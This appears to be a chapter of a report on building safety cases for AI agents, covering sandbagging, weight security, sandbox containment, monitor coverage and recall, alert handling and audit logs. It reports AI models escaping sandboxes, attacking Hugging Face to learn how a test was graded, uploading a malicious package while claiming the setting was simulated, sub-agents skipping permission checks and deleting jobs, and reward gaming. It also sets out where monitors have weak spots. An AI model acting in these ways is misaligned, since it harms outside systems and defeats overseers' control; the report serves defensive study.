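A developer usually doesn't know which row it is in. It can't treat the first row as the default, because 2025 work by OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models behaved better when they recognised a test. Google now routinely assesses this problem. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a separate section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

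During cybersecurity tests, Claude broke into real targets four times after its instructions described them as simulated. A developer that tests a model in settings labelled as simulations learns how it behaves when told that nothing is at stake. The model may behave better or worse in ordinary work, and the developer has no obvious way to infer that behaviour from the test results.

DeepMind's case is especially vulnerable to sandbagging because it tests for the abilities a model would need in order to sandbag. DeepMind therefore cannot use the low scores to rule out sandbagging. Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities is vulnerable to sandbagging for the same reason.

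DeepMind's best defence is that models improve in steps. A model that has just become able to deceive its testers will probably do it badly at first, so a developer that tests often should catch some clumsy attempts before it tests a model that deceives well. The argument is reasonable while the steps are small and people read the transcripts closely. It is weaker after a large jump in ability, or if training has penalised the clumsy attempts and left only the subtle ones. Google checked Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning and found that 99.98% of transcripts appeared comprehensible and 99.85% appeared informative about the model's output. Readable reasoning makes clumsy attempts easier to spot, but these figures can't show that a model has written down everything that influenced its answer.

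Even if a model isn't deceptive, a team may wrongly conclude that it lacks an ability because of weak elicitation, such as a poor prompt, too little time or the absence of a tool that the model will have in real use. A developer can measure how well its team finds hidden abilities by having one group train a copy of the model to fail at certain tasks unless the prompt contains a password. A second group, which doesn't know the password, then tries to recover the original performance. If the second group raises the score from 5% to only 40% on tasks where the unlocked model scores 80%, the developer should assume that its ordinary tests could miss half of what a model can do. Even a full recovery isn't conclusive, because a model that hid an ability without being trained to might hide it better than one trained to do so.

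Training the model directly on the test tasks is a stronger check, because a model that has been deliberately underperforming should improve unusually fast. Developers can also build tests from records of real work, which makes the tests harder for the model to recognise. They can check this by showing the model a mixture of test and real transcripts and asking it which are which. If the mixture is even, a score near 50% is encouraging, though the model could get that score by giving some wrong answers on purpose. A score of 90% means that the tests need rebuilding.

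Larkfield should therefore rely on inability only for a narrow claim about Mason. It might test whether version 4.2, after serious elicitation and with the same tools as Mason, can find and combine the two software flaws it would need to escape the sandbox. If the model fails 300 varied and independent attempts, Larkfield can say with 95% confidence that it succeeds less than 1% of the time on tasks like these, provided it was trying. Mason will perform up to 1.8 million tasks in six months. If it tried to escape in only one task in 10,000, it could make 180 attempts, and a 1% success rate would then give it an 84% chance of escaping at least once. Larkfield's limit for this escape route is 0.03%, so nearly all the protection has to come from the sandbox.

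## Securing training, testing and model weights

Larkfield can't rest its safety case on what Mason is unable to do, so it has to secure the systems around the model. That means protecting the weights, its training and testing systems, and the world outside the company. Theft of the weights is the hardest loss to undo, because whoever holds a copy can run the model without the company's monitors and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The company may not notice the theft, since a thief can copy the file without altering the original, as SecurityWeek pointed out in 2024. Someone who tampers with the training and testing systems can falsify the results on which the safety case depends. The outside world needs protection because a model under test may not have finished its safety training, and testers often switch off its safeguards to see what it can do.

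The possible attackers are outsiders, insiders and the model itself. Insiders include employees, contractors and anyone who has taken over their accounts. The model resembles an insider because it starts work behind the outer defences, but many copies run at once, and it may probe a restriction simply because the restriction prevents it from finishing a task. OpenAI reported that earlier models stopped when they met the limits of a sandbox, while a newer model that can work towards a goal for a long time often kept trying. Outsiders can also work through insiders or the model. For example, a foreign intelligence service might bribe an engineer or plant instructions on a web page for the model to read.

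### What each control adds to the case

Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access that their work requires. Engineers can then check what the model can reach, so the safety case doesn't have to rely on a claim about what it will choose to do, which is hard to support. To claim that Mason cannot read the stored weights, Larkfield has to show that Mason has no permission to read them and cannot acquire it. Permissions accumulate as staff change jobs and projects end, so this evidence should come from the running system, not the design document.

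Separation of duties requires two people to approve any sensitive action. Suppose 50 employees can each copy the weights, and each has an independent 1 in 500 chance of betraying the company or losing control of their account during the year. The chance that this happens to at least one of them is 9.5%. If copying the weights takes two people, a thief needs two such employees, and the chance falls to about 0.5%. Also reducing the group to ten lowers it to about 0.02%. The assumption of independence is optimistic, since a spy who has recruited one engineer will ask who else might help. Two approvers that are copies of the same model should count as one.

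A credential is a password, key or token that a program presents to show that it may use a service. If credentials expire after an hour, one that is stolen or leaks into a log can be misused for at most that long, though a fast agent may need only a few minutes. Each credential should also belong to a single task. If a thousand tasks share one, the logs may not show which task misused it, and revoking it stops them all.

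A hardened sandbox contains as little software as possible and often runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Code that breaks out of the sandbox is then still inside the virtual machine. Network isolation uses firewalls outside the sandbox to restrict which machines it can contact, and nothing inside the sandbox can change the firewall rules. With both in place, developers can argue in the safety case that an escape requires several failures, but they have to show that these failures are independent. For example, anyone who gains access to an administrator account that controls two firewalls may be able to disable both.

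Limits on outgoing data are especially useful for protecting weights because the files are large. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. If Larkfield's secure machines can send out only one gigabyte a day, copying the model would take 1,000 days, and a thief would get less than a fifth of the file in Mason's six months. Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter would cut the time to 250 days. The limit has to apply to the total across all routes, and it doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk.

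It also does little to protect smaller secrets, such as the techniques and know-how that make models better. A person can give some of these away in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal this kind of knowledge. A developer that protects only the weights could still lose what a rival needs to know to train a similar model.

### RAND's five levels

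A claim that model weights are "secure" means little unless the developer specifies which attackers they are secure against. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a RAND report, defines five security levels according to which attackers a system at each level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacks the system should usually withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Attempts by amateurs |
| 2 | Opportunistic attacks by professional hackers |
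| 3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by the most capable state hacking organisations |
| 5 | Those organisations' top-priority operations |

A developer's security level limits what the rest of its safety case can claim. A developer at level 3 can't assume it will keep a determined state from getting its weights, so it has to consider what that state could do with them.

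Companies say little about which security level they have reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that companies' levels are not publicly stated anywhere and offers only a personal estimate. OpenAI lists its measures, including access controls, limits on outgoing data, monitoring and an insider-risk programme, but the list doesn't show which attackers they would stop. Some companies have named targets. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended RAND levels for particular capabilities, and Anthropic said in May 2025 that its new controls were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Targets don't show how well the controls work, so a reviewer should ask who has tried to steal the weights, with what resources, and how far they got.

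Level 5 is still largely a plan. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), the first revision of a proposed standard, describes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national effort to reach that level and warns that AI will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. A system that could stop a criminal gang in 2024 may not stop the same gang once the gang has a thousand capable AI agents, so security ratings, like capability tests, need expiry dates.

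### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Each agent worked in a sandbox meant to keep it away from the internet and the other agents. OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards it gives customers, to see the models' full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand. Agents still escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They later gained control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

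*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the best outside account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is the same Ryan Greenblatt who doubts the value of safety cases. They found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Among the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

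Many of these agents had tasks that could not be solved. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. The agents believed that a grader would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not improve their scores. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and some acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their task.

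The incident showed that blocking an agent's direct connections is not enough to isolate it. A safety case can truthfully state that a sandbox has no internet connection even though the sandbox depends on services that are connected to the internet or shared with other agents. The case needs to claim that no usable path exists, direct or indirect, even if the agent gains control of something it is allowed to contact. OpenAI similarly said that its restriction on direct access had "proved insufficient".

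Contact between agents can also make an escape more likely. Larkfield's claim about its sandbox relies on an escape requiring two separate software flaws. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding each flaw. A single agent then has a one in a million chance of finding both, and the chance that any of 1,200 isolated agents does so is about 0.12%. If the agents share their discoveries, the group has about a 70% chance of finding each flaw and about a 49% chance of finding both. These figures are illustrative, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached milestones together that they probably could not have reached alone.

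OpenAI had evidence against its assumption well before July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed unauthorised internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the affected service and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day agents had built a new board. The leaders handling the outage did not know how significant the earlier contact was. If the company had kept an Assurance 2.0-style safety case, the May observation would have been a defeater for the claim that the sandbox isolated agents, and someone would have had to answer it before testing continued.

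OpenAI points out that customers use its models under tighter controls. In a later experiment, its production software and instructions cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by more than a hundredfold in some cases. That is encouraging for its products, but fewer attempts don't make the sandbox any stronger. As a crude comparison, a hundredfold reduction from 700 attackers would leave seven. The outside investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or planned repairs, so the evidence about those comes almost entirely from the company.

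### OpenAI's new defences

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, set out stricter rules for research. OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for code that a model writes. It has also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that remain in force when nobody needs them. The strictest rules apply to cybersecurity work and to Astra, a family of models that might have reached the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

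The technical report adds that OpenAI is designing its systems to assume that an attacker may already control any one task, service or machine. High-risk work has two separate layers of network isolation, at the sandbox and in the wider cluster, and the company is adding controls to stop a task from changing its own network boundary. This corrects the argument that failed in July, because the safety case no longer depends on any single component working. OpenAI still has to show that no single weakness could defeat both layers.

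These measures did not stop a model in training from getting past a restriction and contacting an outside chatbot on 20 September. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026) reports that the model had an ordinary search task, to identify a person from clues in a blog. OpenAI had described the July misbehaviour as "an outlier scenario" involving impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. The September event is harder to explain that way, and suggests that developers need strong containment for routine training as well as for hacking tests.

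On 23 October OpenAI announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it had built "an offline world" for its models. Its frontier models now have no access to the live internet during training and instead practise searching and browsing on a large, indexed collection of stored web pages. 程 (2026) reports in *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* that complete physical isolation is not yet feasible because OpenAI needs outside services to run and monitor its experiments. The company therefore still has to defend its connections to those services.

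OpenAI then had its strongest models attack the new boundaries. According to 程, they included GPT-6 Astra Cyber and an unreleased model, and OpenAI gave them source code, configurations and documentation. Their goals were to reach the internet, break through internal boundaries and contact agents that should have been isolated. The tests used hundreds of billions of tokens. The models escaped from virtual machines in several ways and found limited internet access through almost every supporting service.

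Some online commenters asked whether the agents had really chosen to do this, since OpenAI had set them the goal. OpenAI had also given them hints in most of the tests of communication between agents. The objection matters if the results are meant to show what models tend to do. But in a containment test, helping the attacker is the cautious choice, because a boundary that withstands a well-informed attacker should also withstand a less informed one. It is more worrying that the models found so much in an environment OpenAI had spent months strengthening. OpenAI says it fixed the problems, but that doesn't show how many others remain.

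A developer can estimate how many weaknesses its testing has missed by planting some of its own. If Larkfield plants 20 and its testing agents find 16, they find about 80% of weaknesses of that kind. If they also find 12 real ones, there were probably about 15 in total, so about three remain. The estimate is too low if real weaknesses are harder to find than planted ones, which they may well be.

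Testing also has to be frequent, because engineers often change these systems and can open a gap by accident. If a reliable test runs every 30 days, a new gap stays open for 15 days on average, compared with 12 hours if the test runs daily. In July the agents went from setting up their main message board to attacking Hugging Face in about three days. OpenAI is working towards continuous testing by its own models, which seems right, though a model might miss the same weaknesses that its developers missed.

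Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. The October results support this view. A safety case that relies on containment therefore also needs evidence about how often models try to escape and how quickly staff would notice. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

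### What isolation costs

OpenAI says that meeting its new standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In mid-August a significant number of tasks involving Astra were still on hold while engineers moved them to safer systems. Even if new approvals take each of Larkfield's 400 engineers only 15 minutes a day, the company loses 100 hours of work daily, about the output of 12 full-time employees. Staff under deadlines will look for ways round such rules, so a control that they will tolerate may protect more than a stricter one they evade.

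Tighter isolation can strengthen one part of a safety case but weaken another, because it makes training and tests less like real use. Customers want agents that can search the web and operate live sites, and 程 notes that removing web tasks altogether would make training a poor match for that work. Stored pages are a reasonable compromise, but they don't change while the model is reading them, and nobody replies to the model. A model may also learn to recognise them, which would weaken the evidence from any test that uses them.

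Poorly designed isolation can encourage the behaviour it is meant to contain. In May an OpenAI agent received a spreadsheet task that referred to files on the internet, which it could not open because the company had blocked its access. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, and the agent searched at length for a way round the restriction. In other training tasks, models earned rewards for using parts of the system they were not supposed to touch, which made them more likely to do so again. Before taking a task offline, a developer should check that a model can still complete it, and should reward the model for reporting when it can't.

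The most sensible compromise is probably to keep new models and tests of dangerous abilities strictly offline, and to allow limited, closely watched access to real sites only after a model has behaved well offline. The later tests would give better evidence about ordinary use, when the developer has more reason to trust the model. They would still pose some risk to outsiders, which the safety case should include.

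### Evidence for security claims

Larkfield can list its security claims with the observations that would disprove them, so that staff know when to reopen the safety case.

| Security claim | Evidence that would support it | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| No one person or program can copy the weights out | Permissions taken from the running system; supervised attempts by staff to copy a dummy file | One account reads the whole file without a second approval, or a copy appears elsewhere |
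| Data leaves too slowly to carry the weights within six months | Measurements of total traffic on every route; trial transfers of a file of the same size | Traffic exceeds the limit or leaves by a route missing from the list |
| An agent cannot reach the internet or another agent, even indirectly | A map of everything the sandbox depends on; attacks by strong models that know the design | An agent contacts an outside address, or a message from one task turns up in another |
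| A stolen credential soon stops working and opens only one task | Records of expiry times; attempts to reuse old credentials | An expired credential still works, or several tasks share one |
| The failure of one layer does not open the next | Tests that begin with the attacker already in control of a sandbox or service | One account, setting or flaw disables two layers |
| Nobody can alter a model's training or tests alone | Logs showing two approvals; unauthorised changes planted to see whether staff catch them | A setting or test result changes without matching approvals |
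| The weights can withstand criminal groups and insiders, RAND's level 3 | An outside assessment; attacks by a hired team with comparable resources and some inside help | The hired team obtains the weights, or cheap AI tools let weaker attackers do so |
| The boundaries still hold after recent changes | Daily test results; the share of planted weaknesses that the tests find | Someone finds a gap that earlier tests should have caught |

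## Monitoring models and acting on alerts

Larkfield's sandbox may have a gap that no test has found. The safety case therefore also needs a claim that someone would notice Mason using the gap and step in before the damage became permanent. The strength of that claim depends largely on coverage, the share of the model's activity that a monitor checks, and recall, the share of bad behaviour in that activity that the monitor flags. Even if both are high, monitoring prevents harm only if someone acts on the alerts in time.

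### When to check, who checks and what they read

A monitor can block an action before it takes effect or review it afterwards. Only blocking can prevent irreversible harm, but it also interrupts legitimate work whenever the monitor flags a harmless action. Suppose Mason takes 50 actions per task and a blocking monitor wrongly stops one action in 1,000. About 5% of tasks would then be interrupted, or nearly 500 a day at Larkfield's limit of 10,000 tasks, and engineers would soon ask for a way to switch the monitor off. Reviewing actions afterwards delays no work, so the monitor can flag more of them and spend longer on each transcript, the stored record of what the model read, reasoned and did. Larkfield should probably block the few kinds of action that it could not reverse, such as deleting a database, and review the rest within a fixed time.

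Anthropic started blocking dangerous actions in its tests after its models broke into outside systems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a classifier that checks for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built a similar classifier for reinforcement learning, with changes meant to avoid rewarding the model for evading it.

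At five minutes a task, reading all of Mason's work would take more than 100 full-time reviewers, so in practice a model reads it first and passes a small fraction to people. The monitoring model may share the agent's blind spots, or might even cooperate with it. Anthropic considered this danger in its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, because other Claude models had helped to score and monitor that model's training. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts themselves, some chosen at random, and found few important misses and no sign of deliberate tampering.

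The monitor can read the model's actions alone or its written reasoning as well. Reasoning can reveal a plan before the model acts on it, if training has left the reasoning informative, but it can also mislead the monitor. In the worst of the four break-ins, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while repeatedly writing that the internet around it was simulated. When Anthropic later ran new after-the-fact monitors over the incidents, those that read the model's reasoning caught the other cases but missed this one because they accepted its account.

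Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. Larkfield could therefore give one monitor only the actions and results, give another the reasoning as well, and investigate when either raises an alarm.

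### What coverage and recall add up to

Suppose a monitor covers 90% of a model's activity and has 80% recall. It catches a single attempt at something harmful with probability 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, and misses it with probability 28%. If the model makes three independent attempts, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.28³ = 97.8%

This figure assumes that each attempt has a fresh chance of falling in the unmonitored tenth. A model that finds one way of doing something will often use it again. If all three attempts take the same route, and there is a 10% chance that nobody monitors that route, the figure becomes

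0.9 × (1 − 0.2³) = 89.3%

More attempts barely help in the second case, because the total can never exceed the 90% coverage.

| How the attempts are related | Caught at least once in 3 attempts | In 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Each is independent of the others | 97.8% | Over 99.99% |
| All use one route, which has a 10% chance of being unmonitored | 89.3% | 90.0% |
| All use one route and one disguise, which the monitor either always or never sees through | 72% | 72% |
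| The model knows which route is unmonitored and uses it every time | 0% | 0% |

A safety case that quotes the first row has to show that there would be several attempts and that they would be independent. Anthropic argued in April that a model which attacked at all would probably attack more than once. It calculated that even at the rate that makes exactly one attack most likely, the model would more likely than not attack either never or at least twice. The calculation is correct, but it includes the harmless case in which the model never attacks. With many opportunities and an average of one attack, the chances are about 37% for no attack, 37% for exactly one and 26% for two or more, so 58% of the models that attack do so only once. Anthropic adds that a model is unlikely to tune its rate so precisely, but at any lower rate an even larger share of attacking models would attack only once.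 The argument is much stronger for a model that attacks often. If the average is five attacks, only about 3% of the models that attack do so just once.

### How Anthropic monitors its own agents

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes two monitors that review internal use after the fact. One, built on Claude Opus 4.6, reads a single reply and the reasoning behind it. The other, built on Claude Opus 4.8, also reads what came before the reply. The table gives the report's sampling rates. The last column assumes that the samples are random and independent.

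| Internal activity | What the monitor reads | Share sampled | Chance of sampling at least one of ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | Reply and reasoning | All | 100% |
| Other replies with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Reply and reasoning | 5% | 40% |
| Actions with a possible impact, from the most common coding-agent software | Reply and earlier context | 25% | 94% |
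| Other requests through the programming interface, with signs of tool use | Reply and earlier context | 0.2% | 2% |
| All other traffic | Reply and earlier context | 0.02%, not consistently | 0.2% |

The second monitor also reads everything that the first one flags. A 25% sample usually covers more than a quarter of an agent's activity, because tasks tend to have many steps and a sample taken late in a task includes much of what happened earlier. This overlap is much less reassuring when the sampling rate is 0.2%.

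In one incident outside this coverage, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The company neither logged nor automatically monitored this employee's use of AI. Old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Staff learned of the sub-agents only because of the deletion. Anthropic thinks the sub-agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a record. The company now has blocking controls that would very likely have stopped the agent from skipping the checks.

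The most detailed recall figures come from Anthropic's April update, when both monitors ran on Opus 4.6. They don't measure the August system exactly.

| April 2026 test | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Agents secretly pursuing a harmful side task, chosen for stealth (reasoning monitor) | 96% |
| Artificial examples of misaligned reasoning, one reply at a time (reasoning monitor) | 72% |
| Artificial transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour (context monitor) | 100% |
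| Attack strategies that a METR staff member devised with medium effort (context monitor) | 7.5 of 10 strategies |
| The best attack strategy from the same exercise (context monitor) | About 0% |
| A difficult set of recorded attacks, then the same set inside much longer transcripts (context monitor) | 87%, then 63% |
| Ordinary internal traffic, where a lower figure is better | 1.2% for the reasoning monitor, 1% for the context monitor |

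An average over these tests would mean little, because what matters is which strategy a model would choose. Anthropic thinks its models would not find the best strategy unaided, partly because the monitors' weaknesses are kept secret. It publishes only general descriptions of them, to keep the details out of search results and the training data of future models. Some agent use escapes the monitors, and there are simple ways to disable them. When Anthropic asked its models to guess the most important weaknesses, they didn't name these.

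The METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new vulnerabilities, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. Mowshowitz first found this reassuring but then changed his mind, reasonably, because Anthropic already knew of problems worse than anything a skilled attacker found in three weeks. He also suggests giving every output, however harmless it seems, a small random chance of review. At a 1% chance, a single attempt would probably go unreviewed, but a monitor would have a 63% chance of reading at least one of 100 attempts.

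A second stage filters flags from both monitors before a person sees them, removing common false alarms and summarising the rest. Researchers read about 50 agent runs a week. In April, Anthropic planted five transcripts of simulated attacks in a day's traffic, and the second stage forwarded four. It had also filtered out two real incidents in which Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs, probably because the filter emphasised the most dangerous kinds of behaviour.

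The August figures for this stage are more worrying. According to Mowshowitz, the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the tests it also discarded most of the real attacks. If the first stage catches 80% of attempts and the second keeps half of those, end-to-end recall is 40%. With 90% coverage, the chance of catching at least one of three independent attempts then falls from 97.8% with the first stage alone to 73.8% with both. A tired reviewer who dismisses real alerts would lower it further.

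*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, objects that Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged artificial attacks but not how often those attacks reached a human reviewer. It also criticises OpenAI's evidence that its monitor had flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. If employees notice only obvious misbehaviour, a monitor could flag everything they do and still miss anything subtle. GovAI asks companies to publish the share of activity they monitor in each setting and the share of test attacks that the monitor sends on to people, and a safety case should contain both figures.

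### From an alert to a stop

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system with five stages: activation probes, which check the numbers inside the model for signs of trouble as it runs, then a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally people. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current traffic. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% of computing.

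In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how monitoring fits with the company's other defences. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that OpenAI now monitors all internal use in which a model has tools, and all output from frontier models in research. If a monitor detects that a research model has reached the internet, the system automatically calls security staff and stops the job. Full coverage would leave no unmonitored routes for a model to discover, but monitors with imperfect recall would still miss some of what they should catch.

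According to the same report, a model in training contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. It then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated.

OpenAI also has a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* confirms the widely reported figure that stopping a job takes 35 seconds, measured from when someone decides to intervene. The delay, which OpenAI is trying to eliminate, occurs because the computers running the model check only periodically whether they still have permission to continue. The system works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program. If Control Room fails, the models stop producing output. This is the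 right default, because a model that disabled the system would also stop itself.

In 35 seconds, an agent that acts every five seconds would still take seven more actions. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and at the same pace that many agents would take 70,000. But in the September case, detection and review took far longer than 35 seconds. If most of the two and a half hours went on deciding what to do, a faster switch would have changed little. A developer therefore needs a time limit for each step and a rule for what happens when someone misses it.

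Suppose that at 2.10 one morning Mason is stuck on a failing test and tries to connect to an address outside Larkfield. The firewall refuses the connection, and the resulting alert goes through these steps.

| Step | Time limit | What happens | If nobody meets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 1 minute | The monitor flags the attempt, freezes the task and saves its transcript | Mason stops, because the monitor may have failed |
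| Triage | 10 minutes | The on-call engineer reads the actions first and the model's explanation second, and checks whether any connection succeeded | The system stops the task and calls a second engineer |
| Response | 20 minutes | The engineer decides whether to resume the task, end it or stop every copy of Mason. Resuming it needs a second person's agreement | The system stops every copy |
| Stop | 1 minute | The central system halts the model and cancels its credentials | Staff cut the power or network to the machines |
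| Search | 24 hours | Staff look for similar attempts in earlier transcripts and in other tasks | Mason stays off |

The first four steps take at most 32 minutes. At 10,000 tasks a day, Mason could start about 220 other tasks in that time, compared with more than 1,000 in two and a half hours. If Mason turns out to have bypassed a restriction, the safety case ends under Larkfield's scope statement, and nobody may resume the work until there is a new safety case.

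One person should be able to stop a job, but dismissing a serious alert should require two people to sign off. The second signature addresses failures that better detection would not have fixed, such as OpenAI's in June, when on-call staff advised that a test could continue despite an alert.

False alarms make staff more likely to dismiss alerts carelessly. If Larkfield's monitor flags 1% of Mason's tasks, it produces 100 alerts a day. If one task in 100,000 contains a real attempt and the monitor catches 80% of those, only about one alert in 1,250 is real, and staff might go twelve days without seeing one. Anthropic found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments, which then stayed in use longer than they should have. To measure careless dismissals, Larkfield can plant a few realistic alerts each week and count how many its staff dismiss.

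### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's evaluations of its models' hacking skills were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but this safeguard was not in force. Anthropic reports that the four incidents consisted of seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each. Even a live monitor with a slow response would have had time to stop them.

Anthropic's main monitoring system did not cover most evaluations. The company watched some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. PyPI removed Mythos 5's malicious package within an hour, but 15 outside machines had already installed it. Anthropic learned of the incident only when it searched its records in July, after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own.

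The July search missed the January incident because it did not cover all the relevant tests. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and the agent overlooked a group of them. The monitor never received the transcripts of those tests, so it could not have flagged the incident, however good it was. Staff came across the transcripts in August while gathering material for METR's independent investigation.

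The wider search that followed shows how many alerts monitoring can produce. Its first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts. At two minutes each, the review would have taken one person about 170 years of full-time work.

Only seven runs among the 9.2 million flagged transcripts were incidents, or about one in 1.3 million. If the second stage had wrongly escalated one flagged transcript in 1,000, people would have had 9,200 false alarms to read. Anthropic's researchers normally review 50 a week, so this would have taken them three and a half years. The second stage therefore has to reject nearly every transcript to keep the review manageable, and it can easily reject a real attack as a result.

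The wider search found all four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. This is good evidence that such events were uncommon, but weaker evidence about how many the search missed. At 95% confidence, a search that finds four out of four known cases could have a recall as low as 47%. These four cases were also an easy test, since Anthropic designed the search after studying them. Planting a few hundred varied examples among the transcripts would have given a much better estimate of recall.

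Anthropic has since extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents. It also asks outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, and to write "You should not access the internet" in the instructions instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording remains a valid instruction even if the sandbox is misconfigured.

### A filter that was off for eleven months

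The other failure concerned people who might misuse a model. For about eleven months and some 133 million exchanges, one setting switched off both the biological-weapons classifiers and their log for Anthropic's contractors. Constantin (2026) explains in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic had intended the setting only for internal use. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, in many cases without screening that could have stopped even a relatively unsophisticated attacker. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the model rather than only rate fixed answers.

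Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, and used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. The company found no evidence of concerning misuse in the remaining 62. Even so, it raised its February rating for the risk from known biological and chemical weapons from "very low" to "low". This was the right correction, because the February rating had assumed a safeguard that was missing for a large group of users. The search makes it less likely that serious misuse occurred, but it depends on the recall of another classifier, and it ran too late for anyone to withdraw help a model had already given.

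The complete absence of flags should have been treated as a warning, because even a good classifier should produce some false alarms at roughly 400,000 exchanges a day, but a reviewer who looked only at the log of flags would have seen nothing wrong. A more direct check is to send a harmless imitation of a forbidden request through every route and confirm that the system blocks it, records it and sends an alert. A daily test would probably have caught the fault after about 400,000 exchanges instead of 133 million. Larkfield's scope statement allows its monitor to fail for no more than an hour while Mason is working, so Larkfield should test each route this way every 15 minutes and stop Mason automatically if the expected alert doesn't arrive.

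## Keeping systems and records open to audit

Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts for missed break-ins only because it had kept them. It had no record of the sub-agent that deleted jobs on one of its clusters, so it still can't confirm what that agent was trying to do.

Suppose an engineer at Larkfield notices in June that one of the company's safety tests has been skipping its hardest questions since March, and that Mason wrote the change. An auditor would want to know which model Mason was running on when it made the change, what it had permission to access and what else it did that day. The auditor would also have to find out whether anyone had removed entries from the record, whether that version of Mason was the one Larkfield had tested, and which later decisions relied on the weakened test. Larkfield can answer these questions only if it designed its systems for such an audit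 before Mason started work.

| What the auditor must establish | What Larkfield has to build | How the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Which model ran | Fixed versions of the model, its instructions, tools and data, each with a digital fingerprint | Recalculate the fingerprints from the stored files |
| With which permissions | A separate identity for each agent, tied to whoever started it | Compare the permissions recorded in March with what the agent used |
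| What it did | One gateway that records every call to a model | Match the recorded commands to changes in the code |
| Whether the record is complete | A log that programs can add to but not edit, and independent records to set beside it | Recalculate the links between entries; compare totals |
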